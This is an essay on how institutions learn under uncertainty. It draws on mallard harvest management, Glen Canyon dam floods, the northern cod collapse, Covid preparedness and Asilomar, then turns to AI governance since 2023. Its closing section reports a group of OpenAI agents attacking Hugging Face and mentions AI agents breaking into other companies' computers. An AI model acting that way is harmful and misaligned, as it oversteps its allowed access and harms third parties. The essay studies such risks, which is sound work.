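The table shows this update. The old and new weights come from the Service's 2002 report, which recalculated them with an improved method. The fits are calculated from the weights, with the best model's fit set to 1.

| Hunting deaths | Effect of crowding on breeding | Weight in 1998 | Fit to the 1999 count | Weight × fit | Weight in 1999 |
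|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensatory | Strong | 0.224 | 0.159 | 0.036 | 0.060 |
| Compensatory | Weak | 0.273 | 0.835 | 0.228 | 0.383 |
| Additive | Strong | 0.222 | 0.234 | 0.052 | 0.087 |
| Additive | Weak | 0.280 | 1.000 | 0.280 | 0.470 |

The fourth numerical column is each product divided by the sum of the products, 0.596. Together, the two models in which crowding has little effect rose from 55% of the weight to 85%. This makes sense because mallards were already numerous in 1998, and a strong crowding effect should have held their numbers down. But the additive models rose only from 50% to 56%. Managers learned a lot about breeding from one surprising spring, but very little about hunting, which is the part they control.

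Even the lesson about breeding is less certain than the numbers make it look. Bayes' theorem divides the weight only among the models on the list, so the least wrong model gains weight even if all of them are wrong. All four models predicted too few ducks for 1999, and the Service later suggested that they might all lack some important factor.

### How much did the duck managers learn?

The first version of the method went badly wrong, and nobody could tell from the weights. In the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2001), the model with additive deaths and a strong effect of crowding had 97% of the weight, while both compensatory models had the minimum of 0.001%. A year later, after a review, the Service gave the same leading model 8% and the compensatory models 45% together.

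The review found that the equation shared by all four models predicted populations about 11% too large on average. The model that predicted the slowest growth looked best only because it offset this error, which also kept hunting seasons about right. The method also left out some sources of random variation, which made the weights on the models change too fast. I think the most useful part of the mallard story is that the managers' procedure was producing confident but mistaken conclusions, and they found out only because people inside and outside the programme kept checking the procedure itself.

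Progress since then has been slow on the original question. By 2016 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service gave the additive models 71% of the weight, up from 50% two decades earlier, though it was over 99% confident that the effect of crowding was weak. One reason for the slow progress is that managers choose a season to suit the number of ducks, not to learn. Years with different rules therefore also differ in other ways, which makes it hard to tell what the rules did.

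Johnson, Kendall and Dubovsky (2002), in *Conditions and Limitations on Learning in the Adaptive Management of Mallard Harvests*, asked whether managers should experiment more aggressively. They calculated how many more ducks hunters could shoot each year if managers knew which of the original four models was right. With perfect control over hunting and no population target, the increase was about 90,000 ducks, on top of 2.4 million. With the actual target and list of hunting seasons, it was only about 20,000, on top of 1.62 million. This gain of just over 1% was worth about $4 million a year to the economy.

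They admitted they were surprised by how small the gain from learning was. A manager who never learned anything but chose sensibly given the uncertainty would do nearly as well. So the best-known success of adaptive management comes from a problem where ignorance did little harm. It is good evidence that an agency can run the cycle for decades, but much weaker evidence that doing so greatly improves the results.

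*Learning and adaptation in the management of waterfowl harvests* (Johnson, 2011) reports that the change in weights led to a more conservative policy than in the early years. In 2022 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service replaced the four models with a single one that estimates how far hunting deaths are additive, so the answer can now fall between the two extremes. The Service updates this estimate every year using new counts, leg bands and the ages of the ducks that hunters shoot, as described in its *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024).

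The signal takes about a year to arrive, and the response has become somewhat slower. Managers once used the May count to set the rules for that autumn's season. They now set them in October for the following year's season, so the May 2024 count informed the season that began in autumn 2025. Simulations suggested that this delay would do little harm. When the pandemic stopped most of the counts in 2020 and 2021, managers used the models' predictions instead.

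The programme now faces its hardest test in a long time. Midcontinent mallards fell from 11.9 million in 2016 to 6.2 million in 2023. Greenhead's *2025 waterfowl population status report shows little change from 2024* (2025) estimates 6.6 million mallards in the wider survey area in 2025, 17% below the long-term average. Split Reed's *Mallard Population Estimate Hits 33-Year Low* (2026) reports another fall this year. Yet Ducks Unlimited's *Waterfowl Season Outlook* expects the Service to recommend liberal seasons in all four flyways for 2027–28. It quotes biologists who blame the decline on drought and wetland loss rather than hunting.

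They are probably right about the main cause. But Ducks Unlimited has many hunters among its supporters, and managers can learn little from a long run of liberal seasons about what a shorter one would do now. If the prairies are permanently drier, old data may also be a poor guide. Managers did agree in advance to consider closing the season only if the number of midcontinent mallards falls below 4.75 million.

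The government also simplified the legal procedure this year. Under the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Process for Authorizing Seasonal Migratory Game Bird Hunting* (2026), officials will issue a memorandum every three years instead of writing new regulations every year. They will still decide on harvest levels annually and will update the memorandum early if the model results warrant a change. This could let officials respond faster, as long as nobody comes to treat three years as the normal interval between decisions.

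### Glen Canyon: learning where the sand was

The Colorado River used to carry huge amounts of sand through the Grand Canyon. Glen Canyon Dam traps most of it upstream, and the supply below the dam is now less than 5% of what it was, according to the U.S. Geological Survey (2026). The remaining sandbars provide campsites and habitat, and sand blown from them helps protect archaeological sites by covering them. In the 1990s nobody knew whether an artificial flood could rebuild the bars, or how much sand the river still had for this.

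In spring 1996 the dam's operators released a large flood for about a week, and scientists surveyed the sandbars before and after it. The flood deposited sand high on the banks, but it also scoured the lower parts of the eddies, the sheltered spots where the current turns back on itself and sand collects. So part of the sand deposited on the banks came from existing sandbars.

The U.S. Geological Survey (2026) explains that operators hadn't timed the flood to follow fresh sand from the tributaries, and fairly high releases during the previous year had left little sand in the river. The environmental study behind the 1995 plan had assumed the sand supply was larger.

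Suppose a summer storm brings 100 units of sand into the river, and ordinary dam releases carry away 15% of what is left each month. After one month, 85 units remain for a flood to lift onto the banks, but after eight months only 27 do. If the operators flood the river then, most of the sand must come from the bars they are trying to build up. They can improve the result by flooding soon after the storm or by keeping releases low until the flood.

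Operators acted on this in November 2004, when they timed a flood to follow sand from the Paria River, a tributary just below the dam, and again in 2012, when they adopted a standing protocol that ties floods to a running account of the sand supply. In July 2024, according to a press release on Publicnow (2024), the government changed the accounting periods and the times of year when floods may occur, to reflect newer findings about sand.

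Scientists could see within weeks what a flood had done to a sandbar, but using that knowledge took much longer. Eight years passed between the first flood and the first one planned around its main lesson, and another eight before that lesson became routine.

Part of the difficulty is that operators can't run the dam for sand alone. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Glen Canyon Dam* lists other duties, including delivering water, generating electricity, protecting endangered species and historic sites, and respecting the interests of Native American tribes. Large floods send water through outlets that bypass the turbines, so that water generates no power.

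A recent experiment on fish shows how these duties can stop a response. As the reservoir shrank, warmer water began to pass through the dam, which helps smallmouth bass breed. The bass are not native to the river and eat the humpback chub, a threatened native fish. In the summers of 2024 and 2025, operators mixed in colder water from deep in the reservoir to stop the bass from spawning, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's (2026) summary of a February meeting.

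In May, Pineda and Peterson (2026) described this summer's choice as one between protecting the chub and sparing customers higher electricity costs. Officials later chose to spare customers, announcing that they would not release cool water this year because of "significant hydropower generation concerns" (Newsday, 2026).

That may have been a reasonable decision. The Bureau of Reclamation has had to take extraordinary measures to keep the reservoir above 3,490 feet, roughly the lowest level at which the turbines can run. In spring the government decided to send it between 660,000 and 1 million acre-feet of extra water from a reservoir upstream. But the experiment didn't end because of new evidence about bass. Officials could learn from more research how many chub a cool summer saves, but not how much electricity a chub is worth. Without an agreed answer to that, they decide according to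 whichever shortage is most urgent.

The effects of a year without a response may be irreversible. If bass establish themselves in the canyon, cold water next summer might come too late to keep them out, even though it worked before.

### Cod: why the catch looked healthy

Northern cod live off southern Labrador and eastern Newfoundland. After foreign trawlers had badly depleted them, Canada took control of the waters within 200 miles of its coast in 1977 and set quotas meant to limit the catch to about a fifth of the fish each year. The rule was sound, but applying it required knowing how many fish there were.

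Government scientists relied mainly on how much trawlers caught per hour of fishing and how much a research ship caught in a yearly survey. Through much of the 1980s, the trawlers' catch rates suggested that the stock was growing well. But catch rates can stay high while a stock collapses, a pattern fisheries scientists call hyperstability.

Suppose cod are spread over 100 squares of sea, with 10 tonnes in each. If the stock falls by 80% and the survivors gather in 20 squares, each of those squares still holds 10 tonnes, and a captain who knows where to look catches as much per hour as before. Fleets also get better at finding and catching fish. An improvement of 5% a year raises the catch rate by 63% in ten years, even if the fish are no denser.

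A research ship that trawls in random squares avoids this error, because on average it finds 2 tonnes per square instead of 10. However, its results vary widely. With ten hauls, it has an 11% chance of finding no cod at all, and a 12% chance of finding cod in at least four hauls, which would suggest that the stock had fallen by 60% or less. In this example, scientists who distrusted such erratic results and averaged them with the fleet's steadier ones would typically estimate a decline of 40% when the real one was 80%.

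Something like this happened in Newfoundland, where the 1986 research survey found unusually many cod. This agreed with the good news from the trawlers and delayed the correction. Inshore fishers' complaints throughout the decade that their catches were shrinking were a better warning. These fishers set traps and nets near the coast and had to wait for the cod to come to them, so they couldn't keep their catches up by following the remaining fish. But they had less influence than the offshore companies, and officials could explain their poor seasons by cold water.

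### Why the correction came too late

The error was hard to see at the time because of how scientists estimated the stock. Once nearly all the cod born in a given year had died, they could add up the catches, allow for natural deaths, and calculate fairly well how many there had been at each age. But the next year's quota depended on the fish that were still alive, and for those they had to rely on the catch rates and the survey. By the end of the decade they could therefore estimate the 1980 stock quite accurately, but that was too late to help them set the quotas that had depended on it.

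In early 1989 they concluded that boats had been taking about twice the intended share of the fish. Returning to the original rule would have meant cutting the quota from 266,000 tonnes in 1988 to about 125,000. The government cut it to 235,000 instead, and made further modest cuts in 1990 and 1991.

A gradual quota cut can be worse than it looks. Suppose a stock of 500,000 tonnes of cod grows by 20% a year before fishing, and the quota starts at 200,000 tonnes and falls by 10% each year.

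| Year | Fish available (thousand tonnes) | Quota | Share taken | Fish left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 200 | 33% | 400 |
| 2 | 480 | 180 | 38% | 300 |
| 3 | 360 | 162 | 45% | 198 |
| 4 | 238 | 146 | 61% | 92 |

The government in the example can announce a lower quota every year even as the boats take a larger share of the fish. A quota of 100,000 tonnes would have held the stock steady at the start, but by the third year it would have to be 60,000. The delay made the necessary cut deeper and therefore harder to accept.

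The fisheries minister had full legal authority to follow the advice, so the problem was different from the one at Glen Canyon. But many coastal towns had little work apart from fishing and fish processing, and the scientists who now asked for a drastic cut had been far too optimistic a few years earlier. The cut was certain to put people out of work at once, while the scientists' warning of disaster might turn out to be another mistake. The government closed the fishery anyway on 2 July 1992, planning to reopen it after two years, and about 30,000 people lost their work.

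Overfishing is a more likely main cause of the northern cod collapse than natural changes. Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman (1997), in *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, studied six Canadian cod populations that had collapsed by 1993 and did not detect a failure in the supply of young fish beforehand. Some people instead blamed unusually cold water and the 1991 collapse of capelin, a small fish that northern cod depend on. The loss of capelin probably does more to explain why the cod took so long to come back than why they collapsed.

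Probe International's *Unnatural Disaster* (2000) blames politics and argues that the collapse would probably never have happened if fishers had held exclusive, permanent rights to the stock, because they would have had a financial interest in protecting it. The argument has some merit, since owners would have had less reason to race each other and no minister could have traded their future catches for votes. But better incentives wouldn't have corrected the misleading catch rates. An owner who believed that the stock was growing would have fished heavily too, at least until 1989, and by then much of the damage had been done.

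### The cod fishery today

The closure lasted 32 years. According to SeafoodSource's *Canada increases Northern cod quota by 55 percent*, the government reopened the commercial fishery in 2024 with a quota of 18,000 tonnes, then raised it to 38,000 in 2025 and 59,000 in 2026. The latest assessment puts the stock in the "healthy zone" for the first time since 1992.

The scientists now have more ways to notice a mistake. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025) describes a model that draws directly on tagged fish, young cod near the shore, a survey by inshore fishers that began in 1995, and counts of capelin, as well as on catches. These sources are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

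They also publish the risks of different catches. In the 2026 assessment, Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2026) compared no fishing at all with twice the total catch that the government had authorised for 2025:

| Outcome by 2029 | No fishing | 85,734 tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Stock declines | 21% | 53% |
| Stock is in the healthy zone | 79% | 53% |
| Stock is in the critical zone | 1% | 8% |

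The new quota lies between these extremes, and linear interpolation would put the chance of decline at about 43%, before counting the recreational catch. Oceans North (2026), a conservation group, remains worried about the increase, partly because a month earlier the government had extended recreational fishing to seven days a week.

The government is paying attention to its scientists this time. The risk of cod falling into the critical zone is low, capelin are near their highest numbers since the collapse, and the plan for 2026–27 covers only one year. Still, the quota has more than tripled in two years. Cod take several years to mature, so one year is too short to see the effect of each increase, and the government has been raising the quota based more on forecasts than on results.

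### The three cases on the five conditions

The five conditions for learning to pay help to explain why the results differed.

| Condition | Mallards | Glen Canyon | Northern cod before 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signal comes before the irreversible step | Yes, every spring | Yes for sandbars, less certain for invasive bass | No, the stock had already shrunk badly |
| It bears on the next stage | Mostly, if the climate doesn't change too much | Yes, once scientists measured the sand supply | No, catch rates described the best remaining fishing grounds |
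| Gaining it is survivable | Yes | Yes, though a badly timed flood wastes sand | Not for the fishery, which had to keep fishing to get its main signal |
| Someone can and will stop | Yes, the Service decides every year | Only when water and power allow | The minister could, but delayed for three years |
| The response outruns the danger | Usually | Sometimes | No |

Duck managers have an easier problem than the others. If they allow too much hunting one season, they can shorten the next, and the duck population can usually regain most of what it lost. The dam's operators can also try again, but only in years with enough sand and water. The cod managers set a quota every year too, so repetition alone wasn't enough for learning to work. Each decision looked reversible, but a quota that was too high left fewer fish to breed and made the next mistake more damaging.

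The quality of the signal probably mattered even more than its speed. Duck managers count the birds over a fixed area, whether or not it holds many ducks. The number of ducks a hunter shoots in a day would be a worse measure, because it might stay high as the birds crowded onto the last good ponds. Cod managers could have used a similar method by tracking the share of the research ship's hauls that came up empty. In the example with 100 squares, that share rises from zero to 80% while trawler crews notice no change.

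AI developers could easily end up in the trawlers' position. Suppose a company judges how safe its models are by the number of failures its testers report, and trains each new model not to repeat those failures. The number may stay low because the models have become safer, or because the remaining failures occur in situations the testers don't check. The company can tell which explanation is right only if it keeps some tests out of training and applies them to situations it hasn't chosen for convenience.

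The duck programme also depended on preparation. Crews had been counting ducks since 1955, 40 years before the first adaptive season. Before anyone used the method, federal and state biologists spent about three years agreeing on what the choices were, what each model predicted and how unexpected results would change the rules. When the cod scientists got the right answer in 1989, the government still had to decide how to respond, and it was still cutting the quota in small steps when the stock collapsed.

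## Has advance preparation paid off when events moved fast?

Canada reviewed its cod quota once a year, which was too slow. A new virus leaves even less time, because cases can double in under a week. What a government can do in the first month depends mostly on what it already has. Covid-19 is the best recent test of such preparation, since scientists and officials had spent years getting ready for something like it. In the 1970s, by contrast, biologists prepared carefully for a genetic engineering disaster that never came.

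### A vaccine design in one day

Coronaviruses enter human cells using a surface protein called the spike. Most Covid vaccines prompt the immune system to make antibodies against it. But the spike changes shape when the virus fuses with a cell, and the most useful antibodies recognise the shape it has beforehand.

Between 2013 and 2019, US researchers worked on this problem in MERS, a rare but deadly coronavirus. They found that swapping two of the protein's building blocks holds the spike in its earlier shape, and that the same swap works in several related viruses. They also tested mRNA vaccines, which contain the instructions for making the spike rather than the spike itself. To make a vaccine against a new virus, a manufacturer only has to change the instructions. One vaccine of this design had already protected mice against lethal MERS.

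| Date | Event | Days since the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2020 | Scientists publish the new virus's genetic sequence | 0 |
| 11 January | Researchers have added the two changes to the new spike, on a computer | 1 |
| 14 January | Moderna receives the design for production | 4 |
| 10 February | A Texas laboratory works out the new spike's structure | 31 |
| 16 March | The first human trial begins | 66 |
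| 29 May | The second-phase trial begins | 140 |
| 18 December | The US authorises Moderna's vaccine for emergency use | 343 |

Several of the early dates come from slides by Barney Graham, one of the vaccine's designers, which the vaccinology course ADVAC (2020) published that spring. Moderna had the design almost four weeks before anyone knew the structure of the protein it copied. The researchers could commit that early because they trusted what they had learned from MERS, and they were right to. According to *mRNA vaccines against viral pathogens*, the Moderna and Pfizer vaccines, which both use the MERS design, were 94.1% and 95% effective in their main trials.

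### Earlier research or crisis spending?

Most of the time that the earlier research saved was before the first human trial. Making clinical-grade protein for a more traditional vaccine typically takes over a year, while the first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine after 66 days. The research therefore saved at least ten months, or less if a crisis would have sped up the older method too.

Spending saved time mainly after that point. Developers normally finish one stage before they pay for the next, since a failed trial makes the later work worthless. In 2020 governments paid for large-scale production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so companies could do many things at once. Moderna took only 277 days to get from its first volunteer to authorisation. It is hard to say how many months the money saved, partly because *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines* gives the normal duration only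 as "multiple years".

The epidemic itself also helped, because a trial can't show that a vaccine works until enough unvaccinated volunteers fall ill. No amount of preparation could have supplied that evidence in advance. Suppose a trial needs 150 cases among 15,000 people who received a placebo. If 0.5% of them fall ill each month, the trial takes two months, but if the disease is a tenth as common, it takes 20.

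A vaccine is useful only if it arrives while people are still getting ill, so the benefit of the months saved by research can depend on the months saved by money, and vice versa. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that designing and making the first batch takes 14 months without earlier research and 2 months with it. Testing and mass production then take 48 months at the ordinary pace and 9 months with crisis spending. The epidemic's harm is spread evenly over 24 months.

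| | Ordinary spending | Crisis spending |
|---|---|---|
| **No earlier research** | Vaccine in month 62, no harm avoided | Vaccine in month 23, 1 month of harm avoided |
| **Earlier research** | Vaccine in month 50, no harm avoided | Vaccine in month 11, 13 months of harm avoided |

The research brings the vaccine forward by 12 months in both columns, but only if somebody also spends heavily during the crisis. That spending brings it forward by 1 month without the research and by 13 months with it.

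This took some luck. The researchers had chosen MERS as a model for its family of viruses, and the next pandemic came from that family. Scientists had long warned that it might, so the choice was sensible, but another 24 virus families can infect humans. If the new virus had come from a family that nobody had studied closely, mRNA would still have sped up production, but finding the right design would probably have taken much longer than a day.

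### Did the countries that looked prepared do better?

In October 2019, just before the pandemic, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and Johns Hopkins University published the Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The average was 40.2, and the United States came first with 83.5.

The first comparisons with Covid outcomes reflected poorly on preparedness scores. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) found that countries with higher scores on the index tended to have *more* reported deaths per million by July 2020, with a correlation of 0.31. The correlation was 0.37 for the Joint External Evaluation, a similar assessment used by the World Health Organization. High scorers were hardly faster at detecting the virus either. Among the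 26 countries that had found cases imported from China by 20 February, the amount of air travel from China explained most of the differences in speed.

But reported deaths are a bad measure for this purpose. A country with few laboratories misses many Covid deaths, sometimes nearly all of them, so poor preparation can make its record look better. Rich countries, which tend to score well, also have older populations. In the same study, each additional percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with a 10% higher death rate, and the index no longer predicted deaths once the analysis adjusted for age. In *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022) likewise attribute much of the strange result to misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier outbreaks.

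Looking only at the major European Union countries and the UK, Goldschmidt (2022) found in *The Global Health Security Index* that the correlation between preparedness scores and death rates also changed over time. It was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021, which means that by then the better-prepared countries tended to have lower death rates.

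In the largest reanalysis, *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (2023), Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal period, in 183 countries during 2020 and 2021. To adjust for age, they divided each country's figure by the number of deaths it would have had if people of each age had died of Covid at the American rate.

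For example, suppose two countries of 10 million people each lose 21,000, and that at American rates 1% of people over 65 and 0.1% of everyone else would die. If 20% of the first country is over 65, we would expect 28,000 deaths, so its ratio of actual to expected deaths is 0.75. If only 5% of the second is over 65, we would expect 14,500, so its ratio is about 1.45, which is about twice as bad for the same number of deaths.

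The correlation between index scores and excess deaths was 0.11 before the age adjustment, too weak to distinguish from chance, and −0.39 afterwards. Preparation therefore seems to have helped, but a correlation of that size accounts for only about 15% of the variation in excess deaths between countries. The result disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues repeated the analysis with excess-death estimates from the World Health Organization and *The Economist*. They attribute this to those estimates relying more heavily on reported deaths. They may be right, but their team included staff of the organisation that produces the index.

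The parts of the index are more informative than the total. Government effectiveness had a correlation of −0.60 with the age-adjusted death ratio, and capacity in clinics and hospitals had one of −0.41. The correlation was weaker for having emergency plans (−0.27) and statistically indistinguishable from zero for practising them (−0.12) and for emergency operations (−0.03). This doesn't prove that drills are useless, because governments that work well may do many other things that save lives. The index also relies on public information, which shows whether a plan exists more reliably than whether anybody would follow it.

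*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* supports the idea that preparation matters most at the start. After corrections for missing data and age, a 10% higher score on the index was associated with a 16% lower death rate after 100 days, but only a 10% lower rate after 300. Goldschmidt's European figures showed the opposite trend, but without those corrections. According to PHCC, a public health group in New Zealand, higher scores predicted lower excess deaths everywhere except on islands, where there was no meaningful relationship. Islands could keep the virus out by closing their borders, so they may have had less need of the abilities the index measures.

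### South Korea's rehearsal

South Korea had plans for an epidemic long before Covid. Its disease control agency had a crisis division from 2007, following the 2003 SARS outbreak, and the country had a national disaster plan. But when a man returned from the Middle East with MERS in May 2015, he visited several clinics and hospitals over about ten days before anyone tested him for it, according to *Factors Influencing the Response to Infectious Diseases*. The resulting outbreak infected 186 people and killed 38, and *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* puts the lost tourism revenue alone at $2.6 billion.

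Testing was a bottleneck because at first only the national agency could test for MERS. Officials brought in 17 local government laboratories on 30 May, five commercial ones on 3 June and 40 hospitals on 6 June, according to *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea*. By then the outbreak was near its peak. The number of tests kept rising as cases began to fall, because laboratories were still catching up.

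South Korea's government more than doubled its budget for infectious diseases in 2016, from about $59 million to $137 million, and worked with biotech companies on ways to test many people early, according to *COVID-19 Responses of South Korea as Hybrids of Governance Modes*. Officials had concluded that a treatment or vaccine for the next disease would take a long time, so they would have to find and isolate patients instead. The legislature also required the government to disclose information about infections during an emergency, which made it easier to warn people who might have caught the disease.

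South Korean officials were already talking to test manufacturers when Chinese scientists published the Covid sequence in January 2020, before South Korea had a confirmed case. Regulators used an emergency procedure to approve a test, and laboratories had it in the first week of February, when the country had only a few cases. Capacity passed 15,000 tests a day that month, according to *Public Health Emergency and Crisis Management*. During the 2015 MERS outbreak, by contrast, laboratories had expanded after the virus spread.

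A head start like this helps a lot when cases grow exponentially. If they double every five days, a country that can test widely 15 days sooner starts with an eighth as many cases. The preparation gave officials more time to react, even though it didn't slow the virus before it arrived.

Three things carried over from MERS to Covid: the network of laboratories, the working relationship with manufacturers, and the knowledge that one missed patient can infect a whole hospital. The MERS tests themselves were no use against Covid. The public also remembered MERS, which probably made people more willing to follow advice, so it is hard to say how much of the faster response came from money and laws and how much from fear left by the recent outbreak.

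*COVID-19 in South Korea*, written in the first months of the pandemic, reports that many experts thought the country's preparations were inadequate. For example, the government hadn't built the specialised hospitals, and the disease control agency still lacked independence from the health ministry.

South Korea's MERS outbreak was a fairly small disaster, but it exposed a weakness that would also matter in a much larger one, Covid, less than five years later. The short gap may have been important. Whatever South Korea had learned from SARS wasn't enough to catch the first MERS patient twelve years later. If Covid had come in 2030, some of the laboratories' experience and much of the public's caution might have faded.

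### Asilomar: a pause, then steps

By 1973 biologists could join DNA from almost any two organisms. Some worried that this would produce a dangerous new germ, such as a common gut bacterium that caused cancer. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that inserted DNA from animal viruses. Grace (2015) reports in *The Asilomar Conference* that everyone complied.

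Biologists could not find out by waiting how dangerous recombinant DNA experiments were. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, points out that the answers would ultimately have to come from the experiments that scientists considered hazardous. The biologists therefore needed a way to run those experiments without causing the accident they feared.

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975 and agreed to resume recombinant DNA experiments under safeguards, with only four or five votes against the final statement. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, the two principles they adopted were to make containment part of an experiment's design and to match it to the estimated risk, so riskier work would need more secure laboratories. The scientists also wanted to use weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory, so that an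 escape would do little harm.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into detailed rules and later loosened them. The dates are mostly from Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 1974 | Berg's committee calls for a moratorium |
| February 1975 | The Asilomar conference ends it |
| June 1976 | The NIH issues its first rules |
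| January 1979 | New rules exempt many experiments and include a procedure for further changes |
| January 1980 | The NIH relaxes containment for many experiments with *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain used in about 80% of studies |
| November 1980 | It relaxes containment and reporting again |
| July 1981 | It exempts most work with K-12 |
| April 1982 | It simplifies the rules but keeps them compulsory for the researchers it funds |

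The evidence arrived long before the NIH first revised its rules. Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH at the time, admits in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the rules needed changing within six months. The molecular biologists who wrote them had consulted too few experts on infection, who could have told them how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic. But the NIH had included no procedure for revising the rules. Hearings, lawsuits and a dozen bills in Congress followed, and the rules hardly changed for two and a half years. Once it had a procedure, the NIH loosened them four times in little more than three years.

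Because the rules were too strict, the delay mainly harmed research. If they had been too loose, the same two-and-a-half-year delay could have been disastrous. Asilomar is a good example of learning in steps, but it also shows that a cautious start isn't enough without an agreed way to change course.

It is weaker evidence that preparation prevents disasters. Grace concludes that the feared dangers were almost non-existent, so the rules never faced a real test. The weakened bacteria also turned out to be hardier than their designers believed. If a catastrophic organism would otherwise have escaped about once a month, rules that halved the rate would have delayed the first escape by only about a month.

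The scientists also had an easier task than AI developers do. Most of the research depended on NIH money, which gave one agency a lot of influence. Evidence of safety allowed researchers to do what they already wanted. We don't know whether they would have accepted evidence of danger as readily, and Grace doubts that a moderate risk to the public would have stopped them. Hurlbut (2025) notes in *Taking responsibility* that people still treat the conference as a model of scientists governing themselves. The conference probably deserves more credit for the moratorium, which required sacrifice, than for the loosening of restrictions over the following years.

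### Does preparation replace reaction?

Advance preparation sometimes leaves less to fix afterwards. Containment does this by making an accident less likely or less harmful. The Korean laboratories and the MERS research instead made the later response more valuable by making it faster.

If *k* is again the share of the danger that preparation removes, and *s* the share of the rest that reaction avoids, the share left over is

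(1 − *k*)(1 − *s*).

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% and the share of that risk that reaction would avoid, *s*, is 40%. Reaction alone would then avoid 4 percentage points. If preparation first removes half the risk, only 5 points remain, and reaction avoids 2 of them. But if preparation leaves the risk at 10% and doubles people's ability to respond, *s* rises to 80% and reaction avoids 8 points.

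This affects the case for building AI sooner. Suppose a company could spend its preparation time doubling the ability to respond, and reaction during a 12-month takeoff would then avoid those 8 points. If the company skips this work to build AI sooner, it gets a 15-month takeoff, but each month of reaction is half as effective, so reaction avoids only 5 points. If the skipped work would only have removed danger in advance, each month of reaction would be worth more without it, but there would also be more danger to deal with.

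Building the ability to respond also hedges against preparing for the wrong threat. Apart from making laboratories safer in general, the Asilomar rules had little value against any danger except the one biologists had imagined. South Korea's laboratories could test for a virus that was still unknown in 2015. But general abilities do nothing unless somebody decides to use them, and they decay if governments stop paying for them.

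We can't tell from these cases how often preparation works. The vaccines, the index and South Korea all concern the same pandemic, and two of them are well known because they went well. A team that spent the same years on a virus that never spread may have chosen just as sensibly, but few people would cite its work as a success. A fair estimate would need a count like Carl Walters's, which included the plans that came to nothing. The index studies come closest because they include countries that did badly.

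The best of these results also depended on earlier work on an unusually similar problem. The MERS and Covid viruses have such similar spike proteins that the same two changes worked in both, and researchers could check this in mice. Nobody yet knows whether today's AI systems are that similar to the ones in a future takeoff.

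## What have AI developers and governments learned since 2023, and did they act on it?

Since 2023, AI researchers have studied each generation of models while companies trained the next, so they have been able to test whether their lessons apply to new systems. By 2026, some of what they saw was alarming enough to justify a change of course.

### The letter that asked for six months

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose the pause if developers refused. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. More than 30,000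 people eventually signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but no leading developer paused.

In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo judged the letter premature. They note that its main argument was about learning, and that it wanted developers to build powerful AI only once they were confident they could manage its risks. Six months with GPT-4 could hardly have given developers that confidence about later models. The failures that worry safety researchers most today, such as AI agents breaking into another company's computers, need skills that GPT-4 mostly lacked.

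The letter's request for outside audits looks better in hindsight. Setting up audits didn't require a more powerful model, but Anthropic only began working with embedded evaluators this autumn. Amodei adds that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence calls for similar steps across the industry. So a pause in 2023 would have been a poor time to learn about dangerous AI but potentially a good time to prepare for it. It's unclear whether people would have used a pause that way, since they had more than three years without one and left much of this work until the end.

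A pause would also have helped legislators keep up. The length of the tasks that AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. If AI progress after March 2023 had been delayed by six months and developers hadn't caught up, each new law would have taken effect when AI could handle tasks only a little over half as long as those it could actually handle by then.

### How much do quiet years prove?

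The lack of significant harm since 2023, which Koh and Sanguanmoo count against the letter, is weak evidence, because a long run without a catastrophe is quite likely even if the risk is unacceptably high. About 38 months passed between the letter and their June paper. If the risk of a catastrophe had been the same every month, these would have been the chances of getting through all 38:

| Monthly risk of catastrophe | Chance of 38 months without one |
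|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% |
| 1% | 68% |
| 2% | 46% |
| 5% | 14% |
| 10% | 2% |

The years without a catastrophe are good evidence against a monthly risk of 10%, but very weak evidence against 1%, which would add up to a 45% chance of catastrophe over five years. Someone who initially thought monthly risks of 1% and 0.01% were equally likely should still give 1% a probability of about 41% after 38 months without a catastrophe.

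Even this overstates the evidence from the months without a catastrophe, because the models of 2023 probably couldn't have caused one. If models have been capable of causing one for only the last six months, only those months count as evidence, and your probability should fall from 50% to about 49%.

Small failures are better evidence because there are more of them. A few weeks after Koh and Sanguanmoo finished their June version, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack did too little damage to refute what Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote, but it helps us estimate the risk. If an incident like this happened every three months and one in 50 turned into a catastrophe, the risk of catastrophe would be about 0.7% a month. Researchers can count the incidents, but they would still have to guess what fraction turn into catastrophes.

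### Do safety lessons carry over to new situations?

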